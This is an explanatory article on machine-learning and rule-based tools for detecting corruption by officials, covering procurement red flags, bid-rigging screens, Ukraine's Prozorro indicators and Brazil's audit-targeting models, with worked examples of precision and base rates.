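# Machine learning that monitors governments: contracts, asset declarations, expenses, and the lessons for overseeing AI developers

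## What it means to monitor officials rather than citizens

Machine learning is software that finds patterns in past records and applies them to new ones. Governments use it mostly to check the people they govern. Tax offices rank returns for audit, customs services choose which containers to open, and welfare agencies look for false claims. A smaller group of tools uses the same methods to check government itself, by examining public contracts, officials' statements of what they own, legislators' expense claims, and the working records of police and courts. Civil servants built some of these tools for their own auditors, while volunteers, charities and journalists built others from public data. A survey of Brazil alone found 31 anti-corruption tools of both kinds.

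Upward oversight means checking the conduct of people who hold public power, rather than the people they govern. Anyone can do it, including a state auditor or a student with a laptop. Those who hold public power include ministers, but also clerks who write the terms of tenders and inspectors who clear shipments.

Accountability originally meant that subjects answered to their rulers. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) traces the concept to 1085, when William I of England required property holders to render a count of what they possessed, which royal agents recorded in the Domesday Books. The relationship has since almost completely reversed, and authorities now owe an account to citizens, but the flow of records has not reversed to the same degree. According to *The Promise and Perils of using Artificial Intelligence to fight Corruption* (Köbis, Starke and Rahwan, 2022),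 most of the data that could expose corruption remains undisclosed, held by governments or companies. A citizen who wants to check a ministry usually has to work with whatever the ministry publishes.

### Who runs the tool and who receives the alert

It matters who runs a tool that checks officials and who receives its alerts. An alert is a record that the tool has singled out and sent to a person or published. The same office can do both jobs, as when a comptroller's staff run a program and read its output. Alternatively, volunteers may run a tool and forward its findings to a prosecutor who never asked for them.

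An alert cannot compel an official to answer, so it matters who receives it. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court, audit office or journalist. The actor has to explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An alert can help inform the forum, but the later steps depend on someone with the standing to demand an answer. Bovens therefore says that transparency does not amount to accountability, because nobody in particular has to scrutinise what a government publishes. Even an official recipient may have only some of the necessary powers. Many audit chambers and ombudsmen can expose waste and suggest improvements, but they depend on parliament to put pressure on the minister.

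Political scientists distinguish public bodies that check one another from citizens who check public bodies. O'Donnell (1998), in *Horizontal Accountability in New Democracies*, called the first "horizontal accountability". It requires state agencies that have the legal power, the will and enough independence in practice to act against unlawful conduct by other state agencies. O'Donnell argued that such agencies rarely succeed alone. An audit office can move public opinion, but in major cases it normally needs a court, or a legislature willing to impeach. "Vertical accountability" is the government's accountability to the population, chiefly through elections, though O'Donnell also included the press and citizens' protests. *Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2017) puts the media and civil society in a separate category, "diagonal accountability", because their influence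 passes through the other two. Journalists and volunteers can raise the alarm about a corrupt politician, but the politician loses office only if party leaders, voters or a court then act.

There is disagreement about who should run these tools. Köbis and colleagues are wary of government-run systems because, to work well, they usually need to link sensitive databases, and whoever controls the linked data can use it for surveillance. Where the rule of law is weak, incumbents can also use an anti-corruption campaign against their opponents. The researchers put more hope in tools that citizens run, but their own examples give some reason for caution. The website of a Nigerian project that let truckers report bribes at checkpoints has gone offline, and the researchers concede that engagement in such efforts often dies out. A state agency has better data and the legal power to follow up, but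 it may lack the independence to investigate its own superiors. Volunteers have that independence, but they need the agency to act on what they find.

Writers differ in how they use "upward" and "downward". In Heald (2022), *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency*, "upwards transparency" means that superiors can see what those below them are doing, and "downwards transparency" means that the governed can monitor their governors. The term "upward oversight" uses the opposite convention, because it refers to the direction in which the checker looks. Heald adds that the choice of label does not affect the substance.

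### Borderline cases

A customs model that checks importers falls outside the definition because it monitors the conduct of traders, even if a government runs it and border officials act on its output. *Pattern Recognition of Scrap Plastic Misclassification in Global Trade Data* (Bin Ramli, 2025) describes such a model. It searches trade statistics for plastic scrap that traders have declared under the codes of more valuable goods, looking for reported volumes that rise as the unit price falls.

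Customs records can also be used to check the inspectors. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) does this for Toamasina, Madagascar's main port, with statistical tests instead of machine learning. Official rules there assign each import declaration to an inspector at random. The economists looked for inspectors who were paired with particular customs brokers, the agents who file declarations for importers, far more often than chance would allow. About 10% of declarations had gone to inspectors in breach of the rule. These declarations carried a higher risk of tax evasion, yet the inspectors cleared them faster and were less likely to find fraud in them. The economists estimated the loss at about 3% of the taxes the port collected. They did not observe any bribes directly, but inferred corruption because other explanations fit the whole pattern badly.

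A cruder check, such as ranking inspectors by revenue, would have put the most corrupt ones near the top. They collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues because they had steered the most valuable cargo to themselves.

Later events in Toamasina show why it matters who runs a tool. After receiving the findings, senior customs managers sanctioned inspectors, suspended the head of the IT department and handed the random assignment to an outside company. The suspicious pairings almost disappeared. But customs still controlled the supply of records, and within months its IT staff had found a way to keep 7.2% of all declarations from reaching the company. The old pairs of brokers and inspectors reappeared among those declarations.

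Benefit-fraud models are a simpler case because they check claimants, but they still appear in discussions of anti-corruption technology. *Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption*, a review from U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, lists the Dutch system SyRI among corruption-detection tools that raised privacy concerns. SyRI linked government databases to identify residents who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Counting such systems as checks on government makes those checks look more common than they are. A welfare agency could use its files to monitor its own officials, for example by looking for a caseworker who approves many claims that pay into one bank account.

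A screen of public contracts that catches colluding firms but no official is harder to classify. Bid rigging is a secret agreement among firms about who will win a tender. Sometimes an official helps, and sometimes the public buyer is the victim. A competition authority that studies only the pattern of bid prices is monitoring companies. But officials set the tender's deadline, write its specification and accept the result. A screen that covers those decisions, and whose alerts reach someone able to question the buyer, is upward oversight even when the culprits turn out to be firms. A screen that looks only for cartels falls just outside that category, although it uses much the same data and can later lead an investigator to an official.

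A central government that monitors local officials meets the definition, because a mayor or a district police chief holds public power. The case is still awkward because, in Heald's terms, superiors are watching subordinates, which can strengthen the central government without subjecting it to any check. Critics make this charge against China's systems for monitoring officials. O'Donnell's requirement of independence does not resolve the problem, since a ministry is quite independent of the towns it audits. The important question is whether anyone outside the ministry can check it. A tool that covers every mayor but no minister provides upward oversight only of mayors, and if the ministry also chooses which alerts about mayors to pursue, it can use the tool against rivals.

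### Labels, scores and base rates

Many of these tools start from red flags. A red flag is a feature of a record, such as a tender having only one bidder, that is more common where there is wrongdoing but does not prove it. A programmer can write red flags as fixed rules, or a model can learn which features matter from past cases labelled "irregular" or "clean". The model then gives each new record a risk score, which ranks records by how much they deserve a human check. The operator picks a cut-off, and records that score above it become alerts.

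Reliable training labels are scarce because corrupt people hide what they do. The Brazilian project MARA used past convictions to estimate the corruption risk of individual civil servants. But convictions depend partly on where investigators chose to look, and Köbis and colleagues warn that political agendas can drive that choice. U4 adds that officials in agencies with strong internal oversight are more likely to appear in the data, and those who escaped detection do not appear as guilty. For the Ukrainian procurement monitor Dozorro, 20 experts in 2018 marked about 3,500 tenders as risky or not, without seeing the amounts or the buyers' names. This avoids the bias of past prosecutions, but the model learned what experts find suspicious, which is not the same as proven wrongdoing.

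Two measures describe how well a tool performs. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of all irregular records that it catches. Interpreting either one requires knowing the base rate, which is the share of all records that are irregular.

Suppose a country signs 10,000 contracts in a year and 200 of them are irregular, a base rate of 2%. A tool catches 80% of the irregular contracts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

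| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Clean | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

The tool produces 650 alerts, of which 160 are right and 490 are wrong. Its precision is 160 divided by 650, or about 25%. Three alerts in four point at a clean contract, although the tool errs on only one clean contract in twenty. Clean contracts are so numerous that a small error rate among them outweighs a high success rate among the irregular ones. In general, with recall *r*, base rate *b* and a share *f* of clean records wrongly flagged:

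precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If the base rate falls to 1% and nothing else changes, precision drops to about 14%. If it rises to 10%, precision is 64%. At the original base rate, cutting the share of clean records wrongly flagged from 5% to 1% raises precision to about 62%. For rare kinds of wrongdoing, the error rate on clean records therefore usually deserves more attention than the catch rate.

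Overall accuracy, the share of all records that a tool classifies correctly, is a poor guide here, because a program that never flagged anything would classify 98% of contracts correctly, compared with 94.7% for the tool in the example.

Published scores need the same care. Bin Ramli reports an accuracy of 93.75%, a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.92 for the plastic-scrap model. If all three figures describe the same test, they imply that roughly a third of the test cases were high-risk and that the model wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. If a model with those error rates were used where only 2% of cases are high-risk, its precision would be about 26%.

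An alert is a reason to investigate, not a finding. An auditor who opened 650 of the 10,000 contracts at random would expect to find 13 irregular ones, while the tool's 650 alerts contain 160. That twelvefold improvement helps someone decide where to send a small staff, but anyone who published the names on the list would be wrong about three times in four. Even among the 160 irregular contracts, some will be the result of botched paperwork rather than corruption.

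False accusations and missed cases also do different kinds of harm when the subject is an official. Köbis and colleagues argue that a false accusation of corruption brings a particularly strong stigma, and once it is public the damage to a reputation may be irreversible. A missed case leaves the loss uncorrected, and if the scandal surfaces later, the public may suspect that people in power tampered with the tool. Raising the cut-off on the risk score spares more innocent officials but lets more guilty ones through. Setting it means deciding who should bear the mistakes, and the choice can reasonably differ between an auditor's private worklist and a public website.

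In practice nobody sees the whole table. Auditors who open only the flagged contracts learn how many of the 650 alerts were right, but they can only guess at recall, because the 40 irregular contracts that the tool missed are among the 9,350 that no one has read. The problem grows if the results of those audits become the next round of labels. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025), which deals with insurance claims, describes the trade-off between pursuing the kinds of fraud the model already recognises and spending some effort on other claims to learn about new kinds. An audit office faces the same choice. If it spends part of its time on contracts drawn at random, it will catch fewer offenders this year, but it can estimate how many it is missing.

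## Warning signs in public contracts, written as rules

Public purchasing is probably the easiest part of government to check with software, because it involves a lot of money and produces standard records. In OECD countries it typically accounts for 10 to 20% of GDP, according to *Social capital predicts corruption risk in towns* (2018). *Validating corruption risk measures* (2023) describes the usual aim of corruption in purchasing as steering contracts, secretly and repeatedly, to a preferred bidder. An official can do that in many ways, most of which leave a trace in the paperwork.

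### What each stage of a purchase leaves behind

When a town hires a company to resurface a road, each step of the purchase produces a record that software can search for red flags, but every flag could also have an innocent explanation.

| Stage | Record | Red flag | Possible abuse | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Tender documents | Requirements that few firms can meet | Terms tailored to a favourite | Technically demanding work |
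| Call for bids | Notice and deadline | No notice, or very few days to bid | Keeping rivals out | A real emergency |
| Bidding | Names and prices | Only one bidder | Rivals warned off, or sure they would lose | Few firms in the area |
| Evaluation | Reasons for rejection | Cheaper bids disqualified | Pretexts for removing rivals | Defective bids |
| Award | Contract and unit prices | Price far from the norm | Overcharging to fund a bribe | Better quality, or a typing error |
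| Delivery | Amendments | Repeated changes after signing | A low bid that the firm recoups later | Fuel prices moved |
| Payment | Invoices | Many amounts just below an approval limit | Splitting bills to avoid a check | A fixed monthly fee |

Counting bidders is easy to program, but judging whether a requirement is reasonable takes an engineer, so programmers use stand-ins that software can calculate. One flag in *Social capital predicts corruption risk in towns* compares the length of the eligibility criteria, in characters, with the average for that market. The anti-corruption organisation Transparency International Ukraine counts the questions and demands that bidders send to the buyer, since more than three may mean that the terms are unclear or discriminatory. For disqualifications, it calculates "lost savings", the gap between the lowest bid and the winning one.

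Other methods of steering a contract are hard to see without reading the court files. *Corruption red flags in public procurement* (Decarolis and Giorgiantonio, 2022) describes a scandal around Naples in which bidders had to visit the worksite and deal with a particular official there. The official passed the names of interested firms to the Casalesi, a Camorra clan, which could then dissuade them from bidding. A compulsory site visit looks like good practice, and Italy's anti-corruption authority did not collect data on it.

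### Combining flags into an index

One flag is weak evidence, so researchers add several together. The best-known result is the corruption risk index of Mihály Fazekas and colleagues. In its simplest form, it is the share of flags that a contract triggers:

CRI = (*C*₁ + *C*₂ + … + *C*ₙ) / *n*

Each *C* is 1 if the contract has the feature and 0 otherwise, so the index runs from 0 to 1. The five flags below come from *Social capital predicts corruption risk in towns*, and the road contract is invented.

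| Flag | Scores 1 if | The road contract | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bidder | One firm submits an offer | One offer | 1 |
| Closed procedure | Direct award or invited firms only | Open to all | 0 |
| No call for bids | No notice in the official journal | Notice published | 0 |
| Long eligibility criteria | Text longer than the market average | 6,200 characters against 4,000 | 1 |
| Extreme decision time | Award within 5 days of the deadline, or after more than 100 | 3 days | 1 |

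The index is 3/5, or 0.6. Suppose a landslide blocks another road and the town phones the only contractor with a digger nearby. That contract also scores 0.6, because it has a closed procedure, no call for tenders and a single bidder. All three flags come from one defensible decision, whereas the first contract looked like an open competition and was flagged for three separate features. An auditor who saw only the scores would have no reason to examine one file before the other.

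For this reason, the index works better on groups of contracts than on single ones. *Computational Approaches to the Study of Corruption* (2022) concedes that no number of flags can prove that an official awarded a contract corruptly, but defends the indicators for comparing hundreds of towns. Over many contracts, the occasional landslide matters less. But averaging does not remove persistent differences, so a remote town with one asphalt firm will score badly every year.

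### Screens for bid rigging

When firms rig a tender, the buyer's paperwork may be faultless, and the evidence is in the prices. The firms that have agreed to lose submit "cover bids" to give an appearance of competition. They don't base these bids on real costs, so the bids tend to be close together and slightly above the winner's.

A common screen is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the bids divided by their mean. Here are two invented sets of bids for the road, in thousands of euros:

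| | Bids | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tender A | 82, 91, 97, 108, 122 | 100 | 15.5 | 15.5% |
| Tender B | 95, 101, 102, 103, 104 | 101 | 3.5 | 3.5% |

Another screen divides the gap between the two lowest bids by the standard deviation of the losing bids. In tender A, the gap is 9 and the standard deviation is 13.6, which gives 0.7. In tender B, the gap is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.3, which gives 4.6. Tender B is the suspicious one because its losing bids are close together and well above the winning bid, as one would expect if the winner had told the losers what to bid.

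Bids can also bunch for honest reasons, for example when the work is standard and every firm buys asphalt from the same plant. Tender rules can cause bunching too. Many Italian buyers automatically exclude bids that are too far from a benchmark, often the average of all bids, which gives each firm a reason to guess what the others will offer. Decarolis and Giorgiantonio call this a lottery-style mechanism that is prone to collusion among bidders but very hard for a corrupt official to steer. Since a rule that protects against one kind of wrongdoing can encourage another, a tool that looks for only one kind will mislead. Price screens are also useless when there is a single bidder, because one bid has no spread.

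### How well flags match known cases

To test a flag, researchers need to know which contracts were corrupt. Decarolis and Giorgiantonio studied 12,786 Italian roadwork contracts awarded between 2009 and 2015, and an overlapping set of 3,553 for which they had the full tender documents. As a proxy for corruption, they used whether the police had ever investigated an owner or top manager of the winning firm for corruption, abuse of power or rigging public auctions. Such firms had won 15% of the contracts. Convictions were too rare to use because convicted firms had won only 1 or 2% of the contracts. Delays and cost overruns, which some economists treat as signs of corruption, had almost no correlation with any record of police interest in the firm.

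That is a looser standard than proof, because the investigation might concern a different contract or might have cleared the manager. The study tests whether red flags help predict that a suspect firm will win.

The flags helped very little. In the larger dataset, they explained less than 4% of the variation, even together with the year, region and size of the contract. Simple statistical models had a precision of about 23% and a recall of about 31%, while a random choice of contracts would have a precision of 15%. Even this small improvement over chance is doubtful. According to the published error counts, the models missed suspect winners in 17% of all contracts, which is impossible if only 15% had a suspect winner.

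A random forest, a more flexible method that combines many decision trees, appeared to do far better. With all the indicators from the tender documents, it reached 100% precision and 91% recall. But the researchers note that random forests tend to fit the data they learned from very well. A forest can come close to memorising 3,000 contracts, so these figures are weak evidence of how it would perform on next year's tenders.

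Only one flag stood out in the larger dataset, and the link was weak. This flag was a scoring formula that gives points for quality as well as price. In the smaller dataset, the link was stronger where more of the points depended on qualitative judgements, which an official can manipulate more easily than a price. Fazekas and Kocsis had earlier reached a similar conclusion from 2.8 million contracts in 28 European countries.

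Prosecutors' results look more favourable. Open Contracting Partnership (2024) credits data from the developer Datanomix with helping Kazakhstan's financial police open 120 criminal cases in 2010 and recover $77 million. In 2021, a related tool for the General Prosecutor's Office led to the cancellation of 505 illegal tenders worth $331 million. Flags can evidently start real cases, but calculating their precision would also require the number of alerts that led to no case or cancellation.

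### Ukraine's 35 indicators

On 30 October 2018, Ukraine's State Audit Service began running 35 automatic indicators on tenders in Prozorro, the national electronic purchasing system. Transparency International Ukraine (2018) listed mostly procedural examples: missing digital signatures, missed review deadlines, tenders with no documents or no description of the goods, and unusually many lots in one tender. Auditors were more likely to examine a tender if it triggered more indicators.

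The project's own description, in the OECD's *Digital tools to monitor and predict risks*, divides the indicators into two types. Some detect an apparent breach of procedure, such as a missed deadline. Others suggest that something may be wrong, for instance because the buyer disqualified all but one bidder or chose a firm with no experience. The system flagged 15% of transactions each week and reported 9% to officials as needing immediate attention.

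The indicators are calculated without human interference, so the project also described them as incorruptible, but a person still decides whether to open a check. *How to Improve Procurement Monitoring* (Kuts, 2023) explains that this person can be the head of an audit office, a deputy or someone else with authorisation, and that the indicators are just one of five legal grounds for a check. Others include media reports and information from members of parliament. The check can last up to 15 working days, and the purchase continues in the meantime.

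The violations that auditors may find also vary greatly in seriousness, which a count of flags can hide. An official who publishes information late faces a fine of 1,700 hryvnias, while one who rejects a bid without justification faces at least 25,500.

Fixed rules also go out of date. Ukraine approved a revised list of risk indicators in October 2020, then changed its purchasing rules in October 2022 to suit martial law. Kuts found in 2023 that the indicators no longer matched the rules in force. A new list followed in 2024. The procedure for applying it, the Ministry of Finance of Ukraine's *Порядок застосування автоматичних індикаторів ризиків* (2024), also covers simplified purchases, which the ordinary procurement law had left out of this kind of monitoring.

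In late 2025 the think tank StateWatch worked with Prozorro to add two flags for the period after signing. One marks contracts with three or more amendments, and the other marks contracts in which at least two amendments cite "improvement of the quality" of the goods, a broad legal justification. In two weeks the flags fired 4,195 times, on contracts worth about €790 million. For example, a subsidiary of Ukrainian Railways had raised the value of a diesel purchase from 1.46 to 1.53 billion hryvnias over five amendments, two of which cited quality.

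StateWatch also read the amendments to 26 army supply contracts, all justified as quality improvements. Most changed bank details, tax codes or other administrative information. The flag correctly identified that the stated reason was false, but it mostly found officials routinely filling in forms badly.

### Do published rules teach buyers to evade them?

Volodymyr Flionts, who developed the citizen-built monitor Dozorro, argued in 2018 that corrupt officials adapt easily once the criteria for a suspicious tender are clear. If a rule flags bidding periods shorter than ten days, a dishonest buyer can allow eleven and exclude unwanted bidders another way. Flionts's answer was to use a machine-learning model instead of fixed formulas.

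Decarolis and Giorgiantonio offer some evidence for the objection. Claims of urgency, one of the most obvious flags, were slightly less common when a suspect firm won. The researchers infer that corrupt buyers avoid the methods they know the authority is watching, and recommend limiting access to information about what the authority monitors.

The evidence is thin, however. The association was not statistically significant, and buyers had invoked urgency in only about 2% of the contracts. In the smaller dataset, one of the clearer warning signs was a bidding period below the legal minimum, which the authority could already see. Adding the indicators that the authority did not track raised the simplest model's precision only from 25.5% to 25.7%. Those indicators should have been more informative if buyers had moved their corruption to the unwatched parts of the tender.

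Decarolis and Giorgiantonio also provide the main reply to the objection, which is that officials give something up when they evade a flag. Suppose an official can easily steer a contract by awarding points for quality, but has difficulty when the lowest price wins. The official will give up the scoring formula only if the added risk of getting caught outweighs the loss of control. Some officials will accept the risk, and the flag will still catch them. Others will switch to a less effective method, which gives honest firms a better chance of winning.

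Publishing the warning signs also lets buyers check their own tenders for mistakes. The Ukraine Crisis Media Center reported that the developers of a set of risk indicators suggested this use when activists in Ukraine received the set. A dishonest clerk can also use such a list to stay just inside the limit. Keeping the list secret would hinder both uses, and would also prevent outsiders from checking whether the audit office applies it evenly.

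The reply is strongest for flags that are hard to avoid and weakest for formalities. A corrupt buyer loses nothing by waiting six days instead of five before announcing a winner. Giving up an inflated price is much harder, because it often funds the bribe.

### Checking prices and payments

Most automated indicators ignore what the buyer paid for each item. *Explainable Detection of Anomalous Unit Prices in Public Procurement* (Babarytskyi, Bilova and Babarytskyi, 2026) analyses 16,103 food items from Prozorro, nearly all published during two weeks of September 2026, to fill this gap. Much of the work was making prices comparable. One school may buy sour cream by the kilogram and another by the 350-gram tub, so the software reads pack sizes from the descriptions and converts prices to a common unit. It then groups items by product code and splits large groups whose descriptions differ.

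Within each group, the method measures how far a price *p* lies from the typical one:

*z* = (ln *p* − median of ln *p*) / *s*

Here *s* is a measure of the group's spread that a few extreme prices barely affect, and the researchers set its minimum at 0.15. With logarithms, a price four times too high counts the same as one four times too low. One buyer paid 140 hryvnias for a kilogram of sugar that typically cost 35. The difference in logarithms is 1.39, so if *s* were 0.25, *z* would be about 5.5. The method flags anything at 4 or above.

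A learned model then ranks the items by how much they merit an auditor's time. Its labels came from Claude, a large language model, which judged 400 items under written instructions and confirmed 54 as worth checking. Of those, 31 were data errors rather than suspicious prices. For instance, frozen fish was listed at 231,800 hryvnias per kilogram because the total for a whole lot had been entered in the unit price field.

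Measured against Claude's labels, the ranking had an average precision of 0.81, compared with 0.51 for the best simple rule. A score of 1 would mean that every confirmed item came at the top of the list. But when one of the researchers checked 80 of the items, they disagreed with Claude on 14 of the 78 that both could assess. With the researcher's corrections, the ranking's advantage over the simple rule shrank to 0.09 and was no longer statistically significant. The researcher was not a professional auditor, so it remains unclear which labels were better.

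The team also planted errors in the data to see which ones the methods would catch. Simple screening found at least 90% of the thousandfold errors that arise when someone confuses grams with kilograms. No method reliably found moderate errors, such as a doubled or tripled price. That is a serious weakness in a tool for detecting corruption, because a careful official would overcharge only modestly.

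Christodoulides (2026), in *The payment heterogeneity index*, starts from the other end of the purchase, with 38,966 payments that the City of York Council in England made between May and October 2025. The index looks for suppliers with an unusual pattern of payments, and multiplies four quantities:

PHI = *M* × *A* × *T* × *D*

*M* is the number of clusters a supplier's payments form. *A* rises when the payments are lopsided. *T* compares the range of the middle 90% of payments with the range of the middle half, and rises when the ratio is unusual. *D* rises when payments vary widely within clusters or when the clusters are far apart.

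A care provider with four clusters of payments between about £2,200 and £3,700 scored only 13.5, because the clusters are close together, which kept *D* near its minimum of 1. A supplier of bus services and other work had the highest score, about 300. It had 81% of its payments in a cluster around £3,100 and the rest in one around £155,000. The coefficient of variation, which can be used for payments as well as bids, ranks the suppliers differently, with a correlation of only 0.31 between its ranking and the index's.

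It is unknown whether the index finds wrongdoing. Christodoulides, a former fraud examiner, reviewed five suppliers and judged the results plausible, but had no confirmed cases to test them against. The 12 highest-scoring suppliers received 23.5% of the money in the sample, but this partly follows from the formula, because *D* measures distances in pounds and so tends to give higher scores to suppliers with large invoices. The high scorers' payments were also more often close to certain recurring amounts, such as £11,050, than other suppliers' payments were. But Christodoulides had identified those amounts from the high scorers' payments, so the comparison is partly circular.

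The index also requires at least 50 payments per supplier. Only 119 of York's roughly 1,900 suppliers had that many, and they accounted for 39% of the spending. The index would therefore exclude a large fraudulent invoice from an occasional contractor.

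## Models that learn which contracts and towns to audit

Most of the red flags in the previous section came from people deciding in advance what looks suspicious. A model that learns from labelled cases may find combinations of warning signs that nobody would think to list. But undetected corruption looks like honest dealing in the records, so the model's builders need a reliable source of labels. They have used expert judgments, random audits of towns, problems visible in the contract records themselves, and cartels proven in court.

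### How investigations bias the labels

The files of police, prosecutors and auditors are an obvious source of labels, but they cover only the cases somebody chose to examine. *VigIA*, a paper by Salazar, Pérez and Gallego on a contract-monitoring tool for Bogotá, calls this the selective labelling problem. Suppose towns A and B each sign 1,000 contracts a year, and 100 in each town are irregular. Investigators distrust the mayor of town A, so they open ten times as many files there as in town B.

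| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular contracts | 100 | 100 |
| Files opened | 300 | 30 |
| Irregular contracts found | 30 | 3 |
| Apparent rate if unopened files count as clean | 3% | 0.3% |
| Rate among opened files | 10% | 10% |

If the builders treat every unopened file as clean, the model will learn that a contract from town A is ten times as risky as one from town B. Testing won't reveal the mistake, because the test cases have the same biased labels. Auditors who use the model will open more files in town A and find more irregular contracts there, which will seem to confirm its predictions.

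Leaving the unopened files out of the training data solves the problem in this example only because the investigators opened files at random within each town. If they had chosen town B's 30 files after tip-offs and found 15 irregular contracts, town B would look five times as bad as town A. Salazar and colleagues add that corrupt investigators may mislabel the cases they handle.

### Asking experts

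Experts can label any tender, including those that no investigator has examined. The 20 experts who labelled tenders for Ukraine's Dozorro did not see the buyers' names or the amounts. This kept grudges from affecting the labels, but it also kept the experts from spotting overcharging or noticing when a school always picks the same caterer.

The software then scored new tenders and sent the risky ones to local activist groups. According to Transparency International Ukraine, it stored its choice if the suspicion proved correct and discarded it otherwise. This should reduce false alarms over time, but it does little to catch risky tenders the software misses, because the activists give feedback only on the tenders it sends them.

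The organisation said that in the 2018 test, the software identified 26% more tenders in which the buyer had chosen the winner without good grounds, 37% more with groundless disqualifications, and 298% more with collusion among bidders. But the announcement omitted the underlying counts and the basis for comparison. A rise from 5 cases to 20 would be a 300% increase. The announcement also omitted the tool's precision, the share of flagged tenders that were actually bad, and a tool can always find more bad tenders by flagging more tenders overall. The organisation also advertised "90% accuracy" without defining it, and such a figure means little if most tenders are clean.

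The developers planned to have the software fully working by early 2019. A later overview, Transparency International Ukraine's *Analytics for procurement*, describes Dozorro's public data tools, a bot that notifies subscribers about changes to a tender, and its network of activists, but does not mention the learning software. It is unclear whether anyone still uses it.

The overview reports that since November 2017 the team had processed about 41,000 risky tenders, sent about 37,000 appeals to authorities and buyers, and "fixed" more than 5,800 tenders worth over $273 million. These project-wide figures don't measure the model's performance, because the count began eight months before the experts started labelling.

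Expert judgement can also enter a model as risk factors. Gilson and Bramili's *Combating fraud and corruption with artificial intelligence* describes a project at Rio de Janeiro's city comptroller that trains models on contract data, budget data and predefined risk factors.

### Auditing towns at random

In 2003 Brazil's federal comptroller, the Controladoria-Geral da União (CGU), began choosing which municipalities to audit by lottery. Each round drew 50 to 60 municipalities, excluding cities of more than 500,000 people. Ten to 15 auditors then spent a couple of weeks in each town, checking a random selection of the federal transfers it had received over the previous three or four years. Because the towns were chosen at random, the results are close to a fair sample of what auditors can detect in smaller municipalities.

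Even when a lottery chooses which towns to audit, the measured rate of corruption depends on how corruption is defined. Economists who read the audit reports found severe irregularities, such as fraud, favouritism and over-invoicing, in 42% of towns at their first audit. Under a broader definition that included possible mismanagement, the figure was 76%.

*Measuring Corruption from Text Data* (Muço, 2025) compares several ways of grading these reports. One research team counted an average of 1.9 corrupt acts per municipality. Another team tried to follow the same method and counted 3.8 in a partly different set of towns. In later rounds, the CGU's auditors recorded an average of 24.9 severe irregularities, because they judged severity by the potential financial loss rather than by the nature of the act. Muço's automated index, built from the text of the reports, explained over 70% of the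 variation in the researchers' counts where the two teams roughly agreed, but only 31% in the auditors' counts.

Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, used the lottery's results to train a model that predicts corruption from a town's published budget. The training worked as follows:

1. The economists made a table with one row for each municipality in each year from 2001 to 2012. The columns were 797 budget items, such as property tax, farm spending and cash. They filled gaps with the average for that item.
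2. If an audit found severe irregularities during a mayor's term, they labelled every year that the audit covered in that term "corrupt". If it found none, they labelled those years "clean". Terms without an audit had no label and stayed out of the training data.
3. They divided the labelled rows at random into five parts, trained a model on four of them and tested it on the fifth. They repeated this until each part had served as the test.
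4. Each model consisted of decision trees built one after another. A tree sorts the rows with a series of questions, such as whether property tax exceeds a certain amount. Each new tree concentrates on the errors that the earlier trees left.

This method is called gradient boosting. If *F* is a town's score after the trees built so far and *h* is the new tree's correction, the update is:

new *F* = *F* + 0.1 × *h*

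The model converts the final score, *F*, into a probability of corruption, 1 / (1 + e^(−*F*)). A score of 0 means a probability of 50%. If the next tree's correction is 1.2, the model adds a tenth of it, so the score rises to 0.12 and the probability to 53%. Adding only a tenth of each correction stops any single tree from having too much influence. The final models had between 51 and 90 trees.

The model classified 72% of the test rows correctly, compared with 58% for always guessing "clean". Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen corrupt case above a randomly chosen clean one, was 0.78, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Of the rows it flagged as corrupt, 72% were corrupt (its precision), and it caught 56% of all the corrupt rows (its recall). Simpler linear models did little better than chance, which suggests that the useful signals lie in combinations of budget items.

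These figures probably overstate the model's performance. A town's 2005 budget could be in the training data and its 2006 budget in the test data, with the same mayor and the same label, so the model could do well partly by recognising towns. In a stricter test, reported in an appendix, Ash and colleagues held out whole municipalities, and accuracy fell to 62.5% and the AUC to 0.63. That test is the relevant one for most of Brazil's 5,563 municipalities, because the audits in the data covered only 1,481.

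The choice of label also mattered. A second model, trained with towns labeled corrupt if their share of irregularities was in the top quarter of audited towns, had a higher AUC of 0.90. But the two models' predictions had a correlation of only 0.51, so a town that ranks high in one model's predictions may not rank high in the other's.

It would be hard to explain to a mayor why the model had singled out a town. The trees used about 450 budget items, and only 55 of them consistently moved the predicted risk in one direction. Farm spending was the item the trees used most, and higher farm spending raised the predicted risk in some towns and lowered it in others.

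### Replacing the lottery with a ranking

In the working-paper version, Ash and colleagues (2021) simulated what would happen if the CGU audited the towns with the highest predicted risk instead of choosing towns by lottery. They kept the number of audits at 203 a year.

| Method | Audits that find corruption | Corrupt towns found per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 46.6% | About 95 |
| Highest predicted risk | 85.6% | About 174 |
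| Highest risk within each party | 83.6% | About 170 |

Targeting would find 84% more corrupt towns than the lottery, or the same number with only 111 audits. A corrupt town's chance of an audit in a given year would rise from 3.7% to 6.7%.

The working paper reports the same gain from the version of the model trained with whole municipalities held out. This is surprising, because an AUC of 0.63 implies a much weaker ranking. One possible explanation is that each of the five models scored every town, including the ones whose audit results it was trained on. If the simulation counted those towns, the real gain from auditing new ones would be smaller. The economists also advise readers to be sceptical of the exact numbers, since algorithms often have smaller effects in real decisions than simulations predict.

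The last row of the table is a response to a political objection. A lottery protects the government from the accusation that it sends auditors to its opponents, and a ranking removes that protection. The model would have audited towns run by two parties, PTB and DEM, more often than others, and it somewhat underestimated corruption in towns run by another, PMDB. The economists kept the model's predictions, but under their adjustment the CGU would rank towns separately within each of the five largest parties and audit the same share of each party's towns. This would lower the success rate by only two percentage points.

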